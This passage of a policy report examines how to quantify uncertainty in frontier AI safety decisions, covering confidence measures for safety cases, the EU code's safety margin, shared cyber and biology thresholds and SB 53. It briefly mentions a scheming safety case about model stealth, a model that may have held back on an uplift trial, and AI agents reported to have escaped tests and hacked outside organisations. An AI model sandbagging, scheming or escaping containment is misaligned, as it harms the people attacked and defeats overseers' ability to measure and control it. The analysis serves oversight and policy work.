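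A developer could also put the probability into the claim itself. It could claim that the chance of losses above a stated level is below a stated percentage, rather than that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weaker claim like this might earn more confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it when the aim is to establish a particular probability. The calculations in a risk model would then be part of the argument, where a reviewer can challenge them, and the confidence score would cover only the doubts that the risk model leaves out.

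### Formal confidence measures in 2026

Newer methods try to keep more information than a single probability. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the three are

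r / (r + s + 2), s / (r + s + 2) and 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 80% and an uncertainty of 20%. Eighty favourable and 20 unfavourable results give nearly the same belief, 78%, but an uncertainty of only 2%. Like Lohn's bounds, this method separates a lack of evidence from evidence that the claim is false.

Herd and colleagues also use different operations for claims that must all be true, for alternatives, and for several pieces of evidence about one claim. If two test suites each have eight favourable results and are independent, combining them raises belief in the claim from 80% to 89%. If the suites overlap, the analyst can average them, and belief stays at 80%. That choice would matter for tests like DeepMind's on stealth.

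Their most useful addition is that the assessor must rate each inference separately from its premise. In ordinary probabilities, the calculation is

P(claim) = P(premise) × P(claim if premise true) + P(premise false) × P(claim if premise false)

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a model failed its stealth tests. The assessor is 60% confident that the model lacks stealth in real use if it failed the tests, and 5% confident if it didn't. The formula then gives 59% overall confidence that the model lacks stealth in real use, so near-certainty about the test results can't make up for a doubtful inference from them. Unlike the product rule, the formula doesn't assume that every premise is necessary. But an assessor can't use it to find out that 60% is too high, and someone who had never heard of the CrowdStrike outage could still give DeepMind's theory 95%.

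Confidence may also need to change while a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same logic to this problem. A case like DeepMind's would need such updates. It relies on the system lacking situational awareness, but the reviewers point out that this ability makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase it.

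The calculations themselves take fairly little time. Diemert and Weber estimate that an argument with about 350 elements would take 14 hours to score with a Bayesian network, 26 with a method that, like Lohn's, builds on Dempster's work, and 13 with Certus, their own method, which lets assessors use words instead of numbers. These totals assume that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, and those decisions account for 11 of the Bayesian network's 14 hours. If each decision took an hour, the Bayesian network would need about 135 hours. The DeepMind reviewers spent four person-months on one argument without calculating a score, and most of the faults they found were in what the argument assumed or left out.

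AI systems can now draft safety cases, which makes it easier for a company to have a well-organised case that nobody there has thought through. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a safety case is becoming weaker evidence that its writers understand the risk. They propose that whoever approves a release should sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and pass tests in which they explain the argument, predict what would change it, and challenge it. They tried the idea on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, starting from DeepMind's scheming argument. They have designed the tests but have not yet given them to a decision-maker.

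## Rules that allow for uncertainty: the EU safety margin and proposed common thresholds

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when its estimate of the risk is uncertain, so it needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act includes one such rule, a safety margin. Researchers have proposed others, including thresholds that all companies would share.

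### The safety margin in the EU code

The AI Act puts extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, sets out one way to meet these obligations, which companies can choose to sign. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

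A company that signs must sort each major risk into tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. These tiers are effectively capability thresholds, though a company may add risk estimates to them. The company then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

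The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model improves after the assessment
- the assessment, for example if testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, which people may get around, switch off or subvert

This covers most of the problems in the chain from a score to harm. The point about past accuracy is the most unusual, because a company can address it only if it has recorded its earlier estimates and how they turned out.

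The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but sets no multiple, percentile or level of confidence. It also lets companies express a risk estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or just a word such as "moderate". A margin of one step, from "moderate" to "high", would be as hard to judge as the gap between Anthropic's "very low" and "low".

Leaving the margin's size open is defensible, since some risks are much more uncertain than others. The company must also give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The office can therefore compare companies' margins and ask the company with the smallest to explain why. But the company doesn't have to submit its report until the model goes on the market, and the office can allow it up to 15 more working days, so any argument about whether a margin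 was appropriate will probably come after the release.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

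The first dispute is about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a more basic question than the size of a margin. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about this after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal probes could open that month. Until the Commission decides a case about margins, companies have to guess what it will accept.

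### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a margin into its capability thresholds. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has an alert threshold, meant to warn the company if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

The margin therefore has to cover future progress as well as errors in testing. In the earlier example of the elicitation gap, a developer whose line was at a 50% success rate had to act at a measured score of about 16% to keep the chance of being over the line at 5%. If it also expects new versions of the model to gain 0.6 in log-odds before the next full assessment, it has to act at about 10%.

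Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable because an alarm designed to go off at a 5% chance of danger will usually be false, and a company that could never reset it would be held up by false alarms. But Google makes that judgement when it already has a model it may want to release. It could reassure outsiders by recording beforehand what evidence would justify moving the threshold.

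The right allowance for elicitation also depends on who would use the ability. Google acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that than it does. For the AI research threshold, it may also use its own experience of how much AI speeds up its work.

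### When a margin and a percentile are the same rule

A company could set its margin by first deciding how sure it wants to be that the true rate of harmful events is below the limit. In the invented cyberattack example, the limit was 0.01 harmful events a year and the best estimate, a median, was 0.003. The table shows how far below the limit the median has to be under different rules.

| Rule | Margin with independent errors | Margin with correlations of 0.5 |
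|---|---|---|
| Mean below the limit | 2.4 times | 8.5 times |
| 90th percentile below the limit | 5.5 times | 14 times |
| 95th percentile below the limit | 9 times | 30 times |
| 99th percentile below the limit | 22 times | 122 times |

The actual median is 3.3 times below the limit, so the model passes only if the developer uses the mean and assumes independent errors. The developer's assumption about correlation can matter as much as its choice of rule. The 95th percentile with independent errors requires about the same margin as the mean with correlated errors.

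A fixed margin and a percentile rule can give the same answer today, but the percentile rule gives the developer more reason to improve its evidence. Suppose the developer pays for a study of its filters that reduces their error factor from 4 to 2. Under the percentile rule, the margin it needs would fall from 9 to 6.3, making the model easier to release, whereas a fixed margin would stay at 9.

The percentile rule also rewards a developer for merely claiming to know more. If the developer narrowed all four error factors to 1.8 without any new evidence, the 95th percentile would fall to 0.0097 and the model would pass. A fixed margin of nine would prevent this, but the developer could instead lower each of its four best estimates by 22%. Each new value would be well inside its original range, so an auditor would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

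### Expected harm as a common unit

Companies define their thresholds so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, proposes common minimums. For misuse, it uses expected harm, calculated in much the same way as in SaferAI's models:

extra harm = s × the sum, over all kinds of attack, of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a successful attempt. The multiplier s depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service, and 2 if anyone can download it.

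The starting point is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper divides this among ten kinds of attack. For password phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed:

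80 million × 0.2 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

All ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year. The next table shows how this total changes with the type of release and the estimate of today's cybercrime costs.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Extra harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $27 billion | $136 billion | $272 billion |
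| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $14 billion | $68 billion | $136 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $8 billion | $39 billion | $79 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, an amount taken from Californian law. Only the figure in the last row is below that amount. A developer starting from unrestricted public access would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% to bring the figure below $1 billion.

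Apart from the total cost of cybercrime, nearly all these inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, which they call "author-calibrated priors". They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and the multipliers have no published source. They have postponed the Monte Carlo step, so every amount in the table is a point estimate. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assume, even the central figure for vetted customers would exceed $1 billion.

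The paper assumes a 60% chance that AI-assisted criminals succeed in attacking a large company's network, because Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, mostly from SaferAI, gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $68 billion to about $52 billion. The paper reports both estimates but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

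The conclusion about public access still holds, but the argument for it may rule out too much. By the paper's calculation, even a model that never finished the range would add $49.9 billion a year in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. Public access to that model would also be far over the $1 billion threshold. Either the threshold is too strict for a yearly total or the paper overestimates how much AI helps with simple crimes. The paper also leaves out how much AI helps defenders, though cancelling 75% of the harm from the simpler crimes would still leave $30.7 billion.

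### A cyber threshold based on one completed attack

For cyberattacks, the paper proposes that a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of finishing The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range, was distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The number of attempts, the software around the model and the budget of 100 million tokens would be fixed in advance.

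To avoid relying on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. Even one completion meets this requirement, so the confidence interval adds no protection. Kimi K3 completed one attempt in ten, which gives a lower end of 0.3%. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten attempts.

The number of attempts also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would run as few attempts as possible, so a regulator should set the number.

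Leading models passed this threshold months ago and now beat much harder ranges. The paper proposes higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks, but it defines a precise trigger only for the lowest level.

### A percentile trigger for biology, with no data to put in it

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does specify a percentile. The threshold would apply if a Monte Carlo simulation put the 90th percentile of uplift above a set level, such as a doubling of an attacker's chance of success. The uplift would have to come mainly from the practical stages of an attack, because models already help a great deal with finding information.

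This rule is cautious because it applies as soon as there is more than a 10% chance that uplift exceeds the level. With an error factor of 2, a best estimate of 1.2 times would be enough. If the rule were misread as requiring uplift to exceed 2 in 90% of the simulations, the best estimate would have to be about 3.4. Anyone who writes such a trigger into law should therefore state which tail it refers to.

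The rule can't be used yet. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable record for any of the three factors in the formula. No existing test that covers the whole process and leaves room for models to improve has been validated by several organisations. Experts could estimate the missing values, but nobody has published stage-by-stage estimates that several companies accept.

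Anthropic's trials show how a figure reported without a range can mislead. Experts who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's preset signal of 2. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. With a standard error of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was above 2. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, which could be noise or a sign that the model held back.

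### The probability of having crossed the line

A developer could also act on the probability that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) designed a Bayesian network to estimate this probability in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They first reviewed the cyber thresholds of leading companies and found them poorly connected to evidence. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Magic, a smaller developer, specifies a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws, but its threshold also refers to "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

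Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain, so that people can see when a model is approaching one. They demonstrate their method on phishing and don't propose one definitive threshold.

In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a model has made the risk from phishing intolerable. In a test, the model writes convincing personal emails, a result with a 90% probability if the risk is intolerable and 30% if it isn't. This raises the analyst's figure to 43%. Reports of fraud then increase, which has a 60% probability if the risk is intolerable and 20% if it isn't, and the figure rises to 69%. If the analyst thinks a rival's model may have caused the increase, the network can include that as another possible cause, and the fraud reports then raise the figure by less.

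The network can't supply the cut-off, which again depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A developer that acts at 10% would have acted before seeing any evidence, while one that acts at 50% would have waited for the fraud reports. The result also depends on the starting figure. If the analyst had started at 10% instead of 20%, it would have been 50% instead of 69%.

### What California's SB 53 requires

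The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that the law penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for missing a standard that applies to everyone.

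This definition sets a severity, but no probability above which the risk is unacceptable. Each developer sets that probability in its own framework. A developer could be in breach if it promised a ninefold margin and delivered a threefold one, but not if it had promised no margin. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

The $1 billion figure also applies to a single event, whereas the expected harm in the table adds up many possible events, weighted by their probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster adds only $10 million to expected harm, although the law is about such disasters. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each add $1 billion, although each is far too small to meet the legal definition. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the figure only as a rough reference.

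### The case for simple lines

A developer with a finished model has a strong motive to adjust any number that would block its release. The harm calculation's result for vetted customers depends on 45 numbers: four for each of the ten kinds of attack and a multiplier for each of five levels of attacker. Someone could change that result through many small adjustments that each sound reasonable. By contrast, the cyber range has only a few settings, and a regulator can fix them all before the test.

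A simple threshold is also harder to dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* prefers asking whether any attempt has succeeded to setting a success rate such as 5%, because somebody would have to defend the 5%. Everyone can see whether a model finished the range. But a company can dispute a 95th percentile by questioning the shape of the distribution, and few board members could tell whether the objection was valid.

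Audits are also quicker and cheaper. At the price AISI reported for Opus 4.6, ten attempts on the range would cost less than $1,000 in computing. To check the figure for vetted customers, an auditor would need data on fake identities, hacked accounts, jailbreaks, monitoring failures and the risk of model theft, and much of that data may not exist.

A common threshold would also apply to companies whose own policies lack one. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the range, but Anthropic's policy no longer contained a cyber threshold. Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to act.

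Some verdicts are so clear that a probability distribution would add little. For automated AI research, the paper proposes a threshold of five times the earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. This gives as much extra progress as doubling the rate for a year, which is roughly Anthropic's own threshold. On the paper's index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16. To reach five times the trend, they would have had to gain 30 points, and no plausible error in reading the scores could account for the difference.

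But companies can still manipulate simple thresholds. The paper notes that a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. A three-month delay would have reduced the ratio for Mythos Preview from 2.7 to 1.6. A company could also test a model with too little effort, so the rule has to specify the token budget. Testing the model alone also can't show whether safeguards have made a dangerous ability safe to offer, so a simple threshold works better as a trigger for safeguards than as a ban on release.

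### Using risk estimates to set the line

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which risk estimates help to set the capability thresholds, and decisions then depend mostly on those thresholds. This would keep most of these advantages.

In the invented cyberattack example, the developer can keep its other estimates and work backwards from the limit of 0.01 events a year to the highest success rate it should accept in tests:

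| Rule for the risk estimate | Highest acceptable success rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Mean, independent errors | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| Mean, correlations of 0.5 | 0.8 in 1,000 |
| 95th percentile, independent errors | 0.7 in 1,000 |
| 95th percentile, correlations of 0.5 | 0.2 in 1,000 |

The model succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts, so it passes under the first rule and fails under the others. The developer still has to choose a row, but it can do so before it has a model to release, and publish the reasons. After that, the testers need only one measurement. Estimating a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts, so the developer might prefer an easier test with a threshold at a higher score.

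*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* endorses this division of labour but doesn't quite follow it. It bases its cyber threshold on when models first finished the range. Deriving the threshold from the paper's harm calculation and the $1 billion reference would have put it much lower, at a level that earlier models had already passed.

A line set this way also goes out of date. If the safeguards in the example turned out to let through a quarter of attempts instead of a tenth, the acceptable success rate in every row would fall by 60%. The developer should therefore recalculate on fixed dates and whenever it learns that an important input has changed, but not because a model has just failed. The EU code already requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if, for instance, their safeguards become materially less effective.
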